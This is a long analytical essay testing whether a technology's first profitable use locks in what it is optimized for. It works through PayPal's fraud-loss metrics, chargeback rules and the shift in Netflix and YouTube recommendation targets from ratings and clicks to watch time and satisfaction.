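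The first niche therefore selects the technology's early traits, and later developers have to start from them. This is path dependence, but it only partly supports the claim that early profits fix what a technology is optimized for. In Levinthal's account, a new niche brings new criteria, and if that niche has enough resources, the technology develops quickly in a different direction. For the claim to hold, the first niche's criteria would have to follow the technology into the second, and in wireless they did not.

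Imprinting is the theory that best fits the claim. Organizational researchers borrowed the term from the study of young animals. Arthur Stinchcombe proposed in 1965 that organizations keep features of their founding period, which is why firms in old industries can differ so much from firms in new ones. In *Imprinting* (2013), a review of later research, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik say an imprint forms when an organization is unusually open to influence for a short period, takes on characteristics that reflect its surroundings at that time, and keeps them after the surroundings have changed considerably.

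The last condition separates lock-in from a response to present revenue. Imprinting also needs no feedback from other adopters, because habits, internal politics and a belief that the old way is right can all preserve an imprint. The theory is less helpful for predicting which characteristics will last. Founders make hundreds of decisions, and most leave no trace. Marquis and Tilcsik also allow for sensitive periods later in an organization's life, such as during a crisis or a major transition. If they are right, a later upheaval may replace any mark left by a company's first profitable use.

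### Metrics that a whole industry shares

Some metrics can become locked in, as the QWERTY keyboard did. N. Anand and Richard Peterson studied the American music business in *When Market Information Constitutes Fields* (2000). Record companies can't observe their market directly, so they rely on a common source of information. For decades this was the sales charts in Billboard magazine. Until 1991 Billboard built its album chart from record shops' own reports of their sales. It then switched to counts from barcode scanners, and country albums rose sharply in the rankings. The industry now saw a larger market for country music and treated it accordingly, though listeners' tastes had not changed overnight.

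Broadcast ratings serve the same purpose in commercial television. A rating is the estimated percentage of households with a television that are watching a program. Broadcasters use it to price advertising time, and advertisers use it to compare broadcasters. A program that people love can have a lower rating than one that more people leave on in the background.

All three of David's conditions apply here. Contracts between broadcasters and advertisers depend on a common rating, each company finds the rating more useful because the others use it too, and years of past ratings would lose much of their value if the industry changed the definition. A broadcaster that decided to maximize viewers' enjoyment would still have to sell its advertising by the rating. Arthur's model can therefore explain why an objective lasts when that objective is an industry standard.

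Even so, ratings are weak evidence that early revenue keeps shaping an industry after its source of revenue changes. Advertisers never stopped paying for commercial television, and ratings count viewers, which is roughly what advertisers want to buy. The BBC, which depends mainly on a license fee, has long asked its audiences how much they appreciated programs as well as counting them. Appreciation could evidently be measured, and the broadcaster with a different source of income measured it more. Present revenue explains this difference at least as well as lock-in does.

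### Evidence from young firms

Most available studies of new companies do not measure whether founding business models last. Löfsten, Isaksson and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of initial business model on the growth trajectory*, studied 481 technology firms that started in Sweden, Finland and France in 2013. They surveyed the firms by telephone in early 2016 about their founding business models and followed their accounts until 2018. Firms that remained stable tended to have started with more conventional models, more modest goals and less risk. Fast-growing firms had more resources early on.

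These results link a firm's initial model to its later growth, but they don't show that the model survived, because the researchers asked about it only once. The survey was also done two to three years after the firms started, when many founders had probably already revised their plans by trial and error. Some of the growth in the data came before the interviews, so founders may have described their original model in light of how the firm had done since.

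There is more direct evidence of persistence in how firms manage people. Löfsten and colleagues cite research on high-technology companies in which the founders' approach to employment strongly shaped later personnel practices. When new leaders changed the approach, more employees left. This identifies a drawback of abandoning a founding choice, but a company's approach to hiring differs considerably from what it tells its engineers to maximize.

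*Measure Twice, Cut Once* (Tidhar and Eisenhardt, 2020) comes closer to the idea of a first profitable use. It compares three pairs of online fashion companies, which sold clothes with personal styling, rented them out or ran second-hand marketplaces. In each pair, one company became large and profitable and the other did not. The successful founders held back growth until they had designed a simple transaction that was likely to make money, then built the rest of the company around it. The others pursued growth first and ended up with transactions that were often complicated and unprofitable.

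Later activities at the successful firms clearly depended on the early profitable one. But six companies is a very small sample, and the researchers stopped following each one when it became profitable or closed, which is too early to see lock-in.

Other work suggests that software makes business models easier to change. Bohnsack, Kurtz and Hanelt (2021), in *Re-examining path dependence in the digital age*, used 632 articles to trace the business models for internet-connected cars. Carmakers had earlier tended to respond to electric vehicles by converting existing car models and selling them in the usual way. As they added digital technology, they had more options, and some could break from their old patterns. One reason is that a company can reprogram a digital product after selling it.

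If that is true of cars, it should be even more true of a website, where engineers can change the ranking formula without rebuilding a factory. Bohnsack and colleagues distinguish lock-in caused by a firm's resources from lock-in caused by how its managers think. Software mainly removes the resource obstacles. Managers who see longer use as proof of a better product may keep the old target even when the code is easy to change.

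None of these studies follows a firm's optimization target through a change in its source of revenue.

### What it costs to switch

A firm can rationally keep a target it would no longer choose if switching costs too much. Suppose a company could earn $4 million more a year, indefinitely, by optimizing for something new. At a discount rate of 10%, that gain is worth $4 million / 0.10 = $40 million today. If switching costs $50 million in new measurement systems, retraining and lost sales, the company keeps the old target. If the gain doubles to $8 million a year, it is worth $80 million and the company switches. Cosma Shalizi's notes *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* give the same rule for new technologies, comparing the discounted gain with the cost of switching.

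This calculation should include only future costs. The company can't recover what it has already spent on the old system, so managers who refuse to switch because of that spending are making a mistake. The result also depends on how many years they count. If they count only the first ten, even $8 million a year is worth just $49 million, and they keep the old system.

A new competitor with the same customers would not have to pay to dismantle an old system, so it could adopt the new target from the start. A sign of this kind of lock-in is therefore that established firms keep the old target while newcomers serving the same customers choose another. If newcomers also choose the old target, it is probably still profitable.

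Staying is efficient when the $50 million reflects real work and disruption, and when the company's accounts include everyone's gains and losses. Switching would then cost society $50 million to gain $40 million. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this first- or second-degree path dependence, depending on whether the original choice looks regrettable in hindsight.

The answer changes if the old target harms users in ways that don't affect the company's revenue. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing $3 million a year, perhaps in hours users later wish they had spent differently. Switching would now be worth $70 million to the company and its users together, more than the $50 million cost, but the company would still receive only $40 million, so it wouldn't switch. Users could in principle pay it the missing $10 million, since the change is worth $30 million to them. But there may be millions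 of users, each losing a few dollars, and many may not know what the company is optimizing for. If someone else pays for the service, as advertisers do, users also can't withhold payment.

Liebowitz and Margolis would call this a remediable error only if organizing the users costs less than the $20 million joint gain from switching. Otherwise, they would say that no feasible improvement exists. That may be a sensible test for deciding when a government should intervene through the same costly channels. But it takes the existing rules as given, and changing who pays or who decides can alter the calculation.

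This happened with Britain's coal wagons. Well into the twentieth century, the railways were still hauling small, outdated wagons, many of them owned by the collieries. Puffert reports Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year. The railways' own return was too low to justify the change, partly because regulations required them either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to compensate the owners, and partly because most of the savings would come only after a large share of the old wagons had gone. Britain replaced the wagons after the Second World War, once it had nationalized both the railways and the mines.

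## Online payments, 1994–2005: adult sites, auctions and fraud

The popular story about pornography also credits adult websites with making it possible to pay online. Payments test the claim about early profits better than video recorders do in one respect, because a payment company keeps a fee from the sales it handles, while the company that designed the recorder received none of the price of an adult tape. PayPal, the best-known early payment company, sold shares to the public in 2002, so it had to publish its revenue, its fraud losses and its main types of customer.

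### Card payments and chargebacks

When someone buys online with a card, the merchant sends the card details to its bank, the acquiring bank. That bank sends a request over a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. If the issuing bank approves, the money travels back along the same route, and the banks and the network keep a small part as fees.

A buyer who doesn't recognize a charge, or whose goods never arrive, can dispute it. If the issuing bank accepts the complaint, it reverses the payment (a chargeback), and the acquiring bank recovers the money from the merchant. A merchant that has already shipped the goods loses both the goods and the money, and usually pays a fee. If the merchant has disappeared, the acquiring bank takes the loss.

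The risk is greater in remote sales because the merchant sees neither the card nor the buyer. According to PayPal's annual report for 2001 (*Form 10-K*, 2002), the company's contracts made it responsible for every chargeback unless it had the cardholder's physical signature, which a website could hardly collect.

### Adult sites as early customers

Adult sites were among the first web businesses with something people would pay for, but they had trouble collecting the money. The Internet History Podcast describes several early methods. A Dutch site founded in 1994 had customers fill in an online form, then phone an automated line with their card number to get an access code. Adult sites also made up a large portion of the first customers of CyberCash, an early payment start-up that required buyers to install extra software. They were later among the first sites to take card payments using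 SSL, a standard for encrypting data sent to a website, which the browser company Netscape introduced.

Adult sites also had unusually many chargebacks. A customer whose spouse found the charge on a statement would often deny having made it, and some sites had 10–20% of their charges reversed. American Express stopped serving adult sites in the late 1990s. Companies such as iBill and CCBill stepped in to process payments for many sites, pooling their risk and keeping 12–20% of the proceeds. According to the podcast, adult sites had to develop their own fraud checks, such as flagging free email addresses and comparing the card's billing address with the location of the buyer's computer.

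This history is plausible, but the podcast is a retelling. It describes the billing companies only as an early model for PayPal and says they did not lead to it directly. American Heritage does not name any of the verification systems it credits to pornographers.

Claims that a particular adult business came first are even weaker. Ron Levi, who founded the adult site Cybererotica, said he invented the now common practice of emailing new users a link to confirm their registration. Christopher Mallick said his payment company, ePassporte, was the first to verify credit cards in real time. The Norwegian publication Teknovatøren repeats Mallick's claim, citing only Mallick. It also puts online pornography at $1.3 billion in 1999, or 8% of all e-commerce, but even if the figure is right, pornography was a small share of online sales.

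### PayPal and the fraud of 2000

PayPal launched in October 1999 as a free way to send money by email. It paid new users $5 to $10 for joining and offered the same for referring someone else, whether or not the new customer brought in revenue. Accounts rose from 12,000 at the start of 2000 to 2.2 million six months later. PayPal spent $14.9 million on these bonuses in 2000, slightly more than its revenue that year.

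In June 2000 PayPal began charging businesses to receive payments. Most of the money those businesses received through PayPal came from online auctions, particularly on eBay. In 2001, auctions made up 66.9% of PayPal's payments by dollar volume.

Thieves with stolen card numbers arrived at about the same time as paying customers. One episode of fraud between July and October 2000 cost PayPal $5.7 million. The table shows PayPal's provision for transaction losses (fraud, disputes and unpaid debts) as a share of payment volume. The figures come from the annual report and PayPal's *S-1* (2002), a share prospectus.

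| Quarter | Losses as share of payment volume | Share of volume paid by credit card |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2000 | 1.04% | 81.0% |
| July–September 2000 | 1.21% | 74.1% |
| October–December 2000 | 0.61% | 56.9% |
| January–March 2001 | 0.48% | 48.8% |
| April–June 2001 | 0.33% | 50.5% |
| July–September 2001 | 0.45% | 53.2% |
| October–December 2001 | 0.42% | 52.3% |
| January–March 2002 | 0.47% | 47.7% |

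In late 2000, Mastercard warned PayPal that it would stop the company from accepting its cards unless PayPal changed some of its practices immediately. Mastercard later fined PayPal's card processor $313,600 for excessive chargebacks, and the processor passed the fine on to PayPal. In Stanford Technology Ventures Program's *Coping with Fraud* (2024), a PayPal insider recalls fraud well above 1% and thinks Visa had the right to cut the company off. The filings show losses on a similar scale, but the threat they record came from Mastercard.

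PayPal responded by building its own detection software. One system, ILYA, examined the characteristics of accounts and transactions to stop fraudulent money from entering or leaving. Another, IGOR, looked for suspicious patterns in the relationships between accounts and transactions to limit the damage once fraudulent money had entered.

PayPal also checked that a user controlled a bank account by making two deposits of between 1 and 99 cents and asking the user to enter the amounts. There were 9,801 possible pairs (99 × 99), so someone who couldn't see the account had little chance of guessing the right one. Verified users could then pay from their bank accounts, which cost PayPal 3 cents a payment, compared with about $1.10 for a $50 card payment. PayPal attributed the drop in losses in late 2000 to its new controls and to the smaller share of card payments.

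### How the loss rate became a target

Suppose a payment company earns 50 cents on every good $50 payment and loses the full $50 on every fraudulent one. One fraud cancels the profit on 100 good payments. If 10 payments in 1,000 are fraudulent, the company earns 990 × $0.50 = $495 and loses 10 × $50 = $500, a net loss of $5. If it halves the number of frauds to 5, it earns $497.50 and loses $250, a profit of $247.50. If it instead doubles the number of payments at the original fraud rate, its net loss doubles to $10.

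PayPal's actual margin was thinner. In 2001 its average payment was $51, on which it collected about $1.47 in fees. Processing and customer service left about 33 cents of that. Transaction losses cost another 21 cents, leaving 12 cents for everything else. At the loss rate it had in 2000, PayPal would have lost 11 cents on each payment.

So the loss rate largely determined whether PayPal's customers were profitable to serve, and the prospectus lists keeping transaction losses low as part of the company's strategy. Fees first exceeded the combined cost of processing, losses and customer service in the third quarter of 2001, when auctions made up two-thirds of the volume. PayPal did not report profits by use, but auctions were its first large source of revenue and probably its first profitable use.

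But PayPal was evidently willing to accept more fraud for more business. In June 2001 it raised the amount that unverified users could spend by card from $250 to $1,000, and warned investors that losses might rise. In the next quarter the loss rate increased from 0.33% to 0.45%, while payment volume grew by 24%. In April 2002 PayPal doubled the limit for American users to $2,000. It described the choice as a trade-off between security and convenience.

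The loss rate also left out some of the harm to honest customers. PayPal froze accounts that its software flagged as suspicious, which kept money from thieves but also locked out people who had done nothing wrong. Delays in getting their money did not count as transaction losses. Two proposed class actions in early 2002 accused PayPal of restricting accounts unlawfully or mishandling customers' complaints of errors.

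### Gambling, adult merchants and the sale to eBay

PayPal classified some merchants, mainly gambling businesses, as "higher risk." Their share of its dollar volume rose from 3.9% in 2001 to 8.0% in the first quarter of 2002. They grew partly because banks had begun to block direct card payments to internet casinos and many gamblers used PayPal to get around the blocks, according to Internet News' *PayPal’s Hands Are Clean, Business Still Booming* (2003).

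These merchants were valuable to PayPal, which typically charged them 3.4–3.9% of each payment plus 30 cents, compared with 2.2–2.9% plus 30 cents for others. At those rates, they would have paid $4 million to $5 million in fees in the first quarter of 2002. Even if gamblers had funded every payment by credit card, the most expensive method for PayPal, it would have kept about $2 million before losses and customer service costs. PayPal reported its first net profit that quarter, $1.2 million.

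They were also less risky than the label suggests. PayPal held back 10–15% of their incoming payments as a reserve and closed the accounts of those that failed its checks. PayPal reported that, under these conditions, customers had not reversed payments to them at a materially higher rate than other payments.

In July 2002, eBay agreed to buy PayPal for $1.5 billion and said it would end PayPal's gambling business, citing "the uncertain regulatory environment surrounding online gaming," according to Internet News' *eBay to PayPal Gamblers*. PayPal paid $200,000 that August to settle with New York's attorney general. The purchase closed in October 2002. Gambling had brought in 6% of PayPal's revenue for the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EBay’s PayPal Is Accused Over Gambling Transfers*. In July 2003, eBay paid $10 million to settle federal charges over gambling payments.

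PayPal dropped adult merchants next. It had never targeted them or tracked them separately. In 2001 it added a subscription feature that it thought might attract them, but all subscriptions together made up only 0.3% of its payment volume in early 2002. Adult sites could also take ordinary payments, so their total share is unknown.

PayPal's reasons for dropping adult payments in 2003 are harder to assess. A spokesperson later told Internet News, in *PayPal Set to Fine Users*, that gambling and adult materials had a higher level of fraud. That seems inconsistent with what the company had told investors about its higher-risk merchants, though those were mostly casinos. In Internet News' *Buy-it-Now With PayPal (Except for Adult Stuff)*, Gartner analyst Avivah Litan pointed to the high profit margins on adult payments and said, "I find it suspicious as a business decision." In a news story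 reposted as *PayPal Dumps Porn Next Week*, one small seller of adult videos objected that it had never had a chargeback. It said opening its own card account would cost too much, partly because Visa charged adult businesses "high risk" fees.

### The chargeback rules in 2026

The card networks still use chargebacks to decide which merchants are too risky. In 2002, its processor and bank could demand a reserve from PayPal if chargebacks exceeded 1.0% of the value of PayPal's card payments. The current rules count cases instead of dollars. Visa (2025) divides the number of fraud reports and disputes each month by the number of settled payments, counting only payments made without the card present. Since April 1, 2026, Visa has classed a merchant in most regions as "excessive" if this ratio is at least 1.5% and the merchant has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes that month. The limit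 in the United States, Canada, the European Union and Asia-Pacific was previously 2.2%.

Visa also applies limits of 0.5% and 0.7% to an acquiring bank's whole portfolio of merchants. These are much stricter than the limit for a single merchant, so a bank may want to drop a merchant that is still within its own limit. According to the payment company Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, the fees are $4 per fraud report or dispute when a bank passes the lower limit and generally $8 when a bank or merchant is classed as excessive, after a grace period for a first breach. Mastercard's separate program starts at 100 chargebacks a month, according to Beancount's *Visa and Mastercard Just Tightened Chargeback Monitoring Again*.

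Visa's formula can count one fraudulent payment twice, as a fraud report and as a dispute. A merchant with 100,000 payments a month, 800 of them fraudulent, has a fraud rate of 0.8%. If every victim also disputes the charge, the merchant's Visa ratio is 1,600/100,000 = 1.6%, over the limit. Visa excludes some disputes that merchants settle early, so a merchant can lower its ratio by refunding customers quickly, without preventing any fraud.

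Some evidence links these rules to the adult sites of the 1990s, whose chargeback rates were many times higher than 1.5%. American Express left the adult market because of chargebacks, and American Banker's *PayPal Causes a Stir Inside the Card Associations* reported that Visa and Mastercard had stepped up their monitoring of high-risk companies that process payments for many merchants. Early adult traffic may well have made the networks stricter sooner.

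But the economics of remote payment seem sufficient to explain the rules. Any acquiring bank may have to cover a merchant's chargebacks if the merchant disappears, whatever it sold. Mastercard fined PayPal over chargebacks from the second half of 2000, when stolen cards were a major source of PayPal's losses and eBay was driving PayPal's growth. PayPal also believed that several competitors had closed or cut back largely because of similar fraud. Visa now uses the same formula for bookshops and adult sites. The origin of the 1% figure in PayPal's contract is unclear, but the networks would have needed some limit on chargebacks even without adult sites.

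### Whether the early customers fixed the target

PayPal received the early money itself. It measured losses as a share of payments and designed its software, account checks and spending limits around that measure. The first three links in the claim therefore hold for PayPal, with auctions as the early use. They may also hold for iBill and CCBill, which depended on fees from adult sites, but there is no good evidence that PayPal took its methods or targets from them.

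The fourth link, lock-in, is missing. Fraud control lasted because every later group of customers also needed it, and a new payment company with no history would have had to control its losses too. PayPal's revenue also stayed close to its early source in these years. eBay's own site and other online trading sites supplied 66% of PayPal's payment volume in the last quarter of 2002, up from 58% in the previous quarter (eBay, 2003). The metric hasn't been hard to change, since Visa merged its fraud and dispute programs into a single ratio and moved the limits within a year.

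Adult sites are the customers most often credited with starting online payments, but they had little lasting influence on them. Billing companies charged adult sites far more than ordinary merchants paid, and PayPal excluded both adult and gambling merchants while continuing to control fraud. *PayPal is getting back into U.S. online gambling* (Rao, 2015) reports that PayPal returned to American gambling sites in 2015, two months after it split from eBay. This suggests that the exclusion depended on PayPal's owner and the law at least as much as on fraud.

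PayPal first aimed to increase its number of accounts, but that target changed quickly once growth had to cover its own costs. The average bonus per new account fell from $2.71 in 2000 to 12 cents in 2001. By early 2002, a new American user had to verify a bank account, deposit $250 and sign up for PayPal's money market fund to earn $5.

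## Streaming, 1995–2025: from paying by the minute to watch time

In the mid-1990s, adult websites began selling live video of performers who took requests from viewers. It cost about $5.99 a minute, according to a late-1990s article in The Village Voice. Performers often had to type their replies, the picture was frequently impossible to see, and any sound was garbled. The sites were still very profitable, which was rare on the web at the time. Virtual Dreams alone was on course for revenue of more than $12 million that year.

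A site that charges by the minute sells viewing time, so it doesn't need a proxy for revenue. YouTube later ranked its videos by watch time, but it probably didn't take this metric from adult sites that charged by the minute. It spent its first years trying to increase a different metric, and by the time it switched to watch time in 2012, adult video had largely moved to free sites.

### What adult sites sold and measured

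The best-documented adult site is Internet Entertainment Group (IEG), a Seattle company that Rose (1997) profiled in *Sex Sells*. Its founder, Seth Warshavsky, came from the phone sex business, where he had charged $39.95 a call. IEG sold live video at $49.95 for 30 minutes. Live video brought in 40% of its revenue and membership fees another 35%.

By early 1999, monthly subscriptions may have become IEG's larger source of revenue. Warshavsky told CBS News in *Internet's Dirty Little Secret* that 100,000 people were paying $24.95 a month, which would come to about $30 million over a full year. He also said IEG had made a $15 million profit on revenue of $50 million in 1998. These are Warshavsky's own figures, and IEG folded a few years later while facing several lawsuits.

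A monitor in IEG's studio showed who was logged on and for how long. But a customer who had bought 30 minutes paid the same whether or not he used them all, and the engineering that Rose describes mostly made it easier to buy. At first, customers had to download a program called StreamWorks, close their browser, install the program and reopen the browser. IEG's programmers took about a month to write software that sent the video straight to the customer's computer. When they introduced it in November 1996, income from live video rose by 30%.

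Other adult sites also worked on getting visitors to pay. Streaming Media's *Soft Porn Hard Cash* quotes an industry average of about 3.3 subscriptions per 1,000 visitors, so sites needed a lot of traffic and even traded visitors with competitors. At IEG's monthly price, 1,000 visitors would have brought in about $82 in the first paid month. IEG paid partner sites 2.5 cents a click, or $25 per 1,000 visitors.

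Ron Levi of Cybererotica built a tool in 1996 to count individual visitors instead of raw clicks, according to the Internet History Podcast. By 1997 he was paying partner sites for each click, and he later paid only when a visitor signed up. The podcast notes that mainstream advertisers adopted similar payment methods in the early 2000s, but it doesn't show that they learned them from Levi. Either way, these methods measure how well a site attracts customers, not how long anyone watches.

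The evidence is better for technical work on video itself. In 1994 a Dutch site, the Red Light District, developed a simple system for streaming compressed video. Danni Ashe, a performer who ran her own site, had a system called DanniVision. According to the podcast, by the mid-1990s some adult sites could play video inside a web page without extra software and let viewers skip back and forth. IEG's designers spent much of their time on compression so that pages would load over slow modems.

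Adult sites also relied on other companies' technology. StreamWorks came from Xing Technology, and many sites used video software from RealNetworks and Microsoft. A Wired writer told CBS that the pornographers' inventions would probably "eventually filter out into the mainstream," but neither Rose nor the podcast traces a particular method from an adult site to Netflix or YouTube.

The documented influence runs from YouTube to adult video. After YouTube appeared in 2005, adult sites such as YouPorn and RedTube copied its format, offering free videos that users had supposedly uploaded. Many of the videos were pirated. Sales of adult DVDs fell by 15% in 2006, their first decline.

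Advertising and subscription fees then became the porn industry's main sources of revenue, according to the online exhibit *Porn 2.0 & Market Hxstory*. Fabian Thylmann, a German programmer who had made money from software that tracked ad clicks, bought several of the largest free sites, including Pornhub. Pornhub later paid performers an average of about 60 cents per 1,000 free views.

Click tracking therefore survived the move from paid sites to free ones. But the free sites earned part of their income from advertising, and advertisers and partner sites still paid for clicks. The metric survived because it continued to make money, so its survival is not evidence of lock-in. The free sites did not charge by the minute, although doing so had been very profitable.

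### Netflix and the star rating

When Netflix still rented DVDs by post, it treated recommendation mainly as predicting how many stars, from one to five, a member would give a film. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who both worked at Netflix, explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that this was partly because a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched the disc. The company held a public competition, the Netflix Prize, to make these predictions more accurate.

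A system can predict ratings accurately without making useful recommendations. If it correctly predicts that a member will give a film two stars, it still hasn't helped them find anything to watch. A member may also expect to give a demanding documentary five stars but not want to watch it after work.

Once Netflix began streaming films, it could see what each member watched, when and on which device, and which recommendations they ignored. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that the days when star ratings were the focus had "long passed." By 2015, Netflix judged changes to its recommendations mainly by their effect on retention. Because all its revenue came from monthly subscriptions that members could easily cancel, the company reasoned that raising revenue through a better product was roughly the same as giving members more value.

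Retention is hard to use in practice because it changes so little. Suppose half the members in a test are still subscribed at the end, and the company wants to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points between two versions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculate that it needs about 2 million members in each group. With groups of that size, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

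√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000,000) = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points.

A difference of 0.1 points is twice that, which is roughly the usual threshold for treating a result as more than chance.

Netflix therefore also used members' viewing time as a measure, which it had found correlated strongly with retention. Its A/B tests typically lasted two to six months, much longer than the week or two common on other platforms. More of these tests increased total viewing than measurably increased retention.

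The company also distrusted results in which retention rose but viewing did not. It usually assumed they were due to chance and reran the test, and the gain usually disappeared. This is reasonable, since a small change in retention can easily occur by chance. But it also means that an improvement that led members to watch less and stay longer would have faced more doubt from the company than one that led them to watch more.

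Viewing time was also a flawed proxy. A film might occupy a member for one evening and a long series for several weeks, so counting hours greatly overvalued series, while counting the different titles a member discovered probably overvalued films. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt listed this as an open problem.

Netflix's change of target is evidence against lock-in. The company had built its recommendations around star ratings and held a public competition that rewarded people for predicting them, yet it adopted other targets once its business changed. Switching was also fairly easy, because Netflix could keep the old system without organizing everything around it. In 2015 it still used algorithms from the competition, but only to predict the ratings it displayed alongside a title's synopsis and any awards.

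The Netflix case is a weaker test of the claim about early profits than it first appears, because members had also paid monthly fees for DVDs. Streaming changed the available data and the cost of serving customers, but the source of revenue stayed much the same. Netflix paid postage on each extra disc, so it had less reason to encourage heavy use of DVDs than of streaming. Both the new data and Netflix's revenue at the time could explain the switch.

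### YouTube drops the click

YouTube's first recommendations, in 2008, were a page of popular videos. Most people arrived through searches or links from other sites. By early 2011, the search and recommendations team was putting views above everything else, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. The team used machine learning to maximize clicks, and views grew rapidly.

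The team then noticed that people were hopping from video to video instead of finishing them. *On YouTube's recommendation system* describes someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. They click on a promising title, find a person in a bedroom talking about the match, then try another video and find the same thing, so the search produces more clicks the more often it fails.

In March 2012, YouTube changed its suggested videos to favor those that increased viewing time across the whole session, including time spent on videos watched afterwards. Views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube kept the change. In October, it announced that it was adjusting its search rankings in the same way.

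YouTube gave its reasons in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It argued that people who watched more were happier with what they had found. More viewing also created more opportunities for revenue, and YouTube wanted some of the hours households spent watching television. It admitted that ranking by views had rewarded videos for attracting clicks with misleading or suggestive thumbnails.

The switch to watch time is fairly strong evidence that YouTube's first metric was not locked in. The company had years of data on views, its creators were used to them, and the change immediately made its most visible number worse. But revenue still came mainly from advertising, so the switch is little evidence of what happens when new customers start paying. Both metrics measured engagement, though watch time probably tracked viewers' interests and YouTube's revenue better.

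### How to rank by expected watch time

A recommendation system has to choose a video before the viewer decides whether to click. In 2016, three YouTube engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, published a method that ranks videos by expected watch time per showing, which is the probability of a click multiplied by the average time watched after a click.

Suppose viewers click on video A 10% of the time and watch it for one minute, and click on video B 4% of the time and watch it for ten minutes.

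| For every 1,000 showings | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Showings without a click | 900 | 960 |
| Total minutes watched | 100 | 400 |
| Expected minutes per showing | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Weighted odds | 100/900 = 0.11 | 400/960 = 0.42 |

Ranking by clicks puts A first. Ranking by expected minutes puts B first by a factor of four.

The last row shows how the method estimates those minutes. It uses a weighted version of logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event from past examples. A's ordinary odds of a click are 100 to 900. The weighted version counts each click once for every minute watched, and each showing without a click once. B's 40 clicks then count as 400, so its odds become 400 to 960.

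srome, in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, works through why these odds approximate expected watch time. If p is the probability of a click and t is the average time watched after one, expected watch time is pt. The weighted odds are

pt / (1 − p).

When p is small, 1 − p is close to one and the two are nearly equal.

The approximation can go wrong when clicks are common. Suppose viewers click on one video half the time and watch for a minute, and click on another 10% of the time and watch for eight minutes. The second has the higher expected watch time, 0.8 minutes against 0.5, but its weighted odds are lower, 0.89 against 1.0, so the method ranks it below the first.

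The technique was still common in 2025, when *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* proposed predicting viewing time directly instead. Its method uses a statistical distribution suited to data in which most values are zero, because most recommendations lead to no viewing. The paper describes the core business objectives as viewing time "and, consequently, revenue." The new method raised both in an online A/B test.

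### Satisfaction surveys

Ranking by expected watch time solves the Wimbledon problem, but it treats every minute as equally valuable. YouTube later acknowledged that this was wrong. In its account of the recommendation system, an engineer who had worked on it for more than a decade describes staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

In 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction," a spokesperson told Fortune (2019). It used surveys, likes, dislikes and shares. Fortune also reported that YouTube had introduced two internal metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time." People familiar with the plans said the metrics affected search results and advertising as well as recommendations.

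YouTube has described one version of this idea. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Since most people don't answer, it trains a model to predict what they would have said. It keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

This can reverse the ranking in the earlier example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that viewers would give four or five stars to 90% of the time spent on A but only 20% of the time spent on B. The expected valued minutes per showing are 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 for A and 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 for B, so A ranks slightly higher. YouTube hasn't published the weight it gives to these predictions, so it is hard to know how often they change what people see.

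The surveys measure satisfaction with a single video, which is different from wellbeing. YouTube also accepts that satisfaction is not always enough, noting that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Since 2019 it has demoted misleading videos that come close to breaking its rules. In the United States, the time people spent watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%.

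YouTube had a financial reason for this, because many advertisers refuse to advertise on such videos. The company therefore earns nothing from some of the time people spend watching them, so current revenue can explain why it departed from maximizing watch time here. Demoting low-quality videos also doesn't always reduce viewing. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

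### Subscriptions and advertising

Subscriptions and advertising both give a company reasons to increase viewing, but not equally for every viewer. A subscription service earns the same fee from someone who watches for 5 hours a month as from someone who watches for 50. An ad-funded service earns ten times as much from the second person if it shows both viewers the same number of equally valuable ads per hour.

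YouTube's revenue is close to the second case. By December 2025, its short videos, called Shorts, were earning as much per hour watched in the United States as its longer ones, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication. YouTube's income depends heavily on how many hours people watch, whichever format they choose.

For a subscription service, viewing matters mainly because it may prevent cancellations. Suppose a service charges $10 a month and 3% of its members cancel each month. The average member stays for about 33 months and pays $333 in total. If more viewing reduces cancellations to 2.9%, that total rises to $345. The service therefore has a good reason to help a dissatisfied member find something to watch, but a much weaker reason to persuade a contented member to watch another episode.

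A company that relies on viewing time as a proxy may overlook this difference. Netflix's tests compared the median and other points in the distribution of hours, so a few heavy viewers alone couldn't decide the result. But the measure still couldn't show whether the extra hours came from members who had been about to leave. Netflix estimated in 2015 that its recommendations and personalization saved it more than $1 billion a year by reducing cancellations.

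Subscription revenue did not lead to more use of ratings either. Netflix moved from star ratings to viewing and retention, while YouTube, which depended on advertising, began using star ratings alongside watch time. Each company seems to have been correcting the weaknesses of its previous metric. Netflix wanted to know what people would actually watch, which ratings didn't measure, and YouTube couldn't tell from watch time whether people were glad they had watched.

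Viewing remains central to how researchers evaluate Netflix. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* describes a study that used experiments on the Netflix homepage to estimate how much viewing each title adds. In the researchers' model, the current recommendation system did better than alternatives such as random suggestions. The researchers chose viewing as their measure, and their choice is not a statement of company policy. Netflix has sold a cheaper plan with advertising since 2022, which gives it a more direct reason to increase viewing than when all its revenue came from fees.

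YouTube describes its aim more broadly. In an interview the company published on September 1, 2026, Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, said the system is meant to provide long-term value to users. YouTube judges this by whether people return and feel the service was worthwhile. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," Beaupré said, according to PPC Land. Watch time may count for more on televisions and likes for more on phones.

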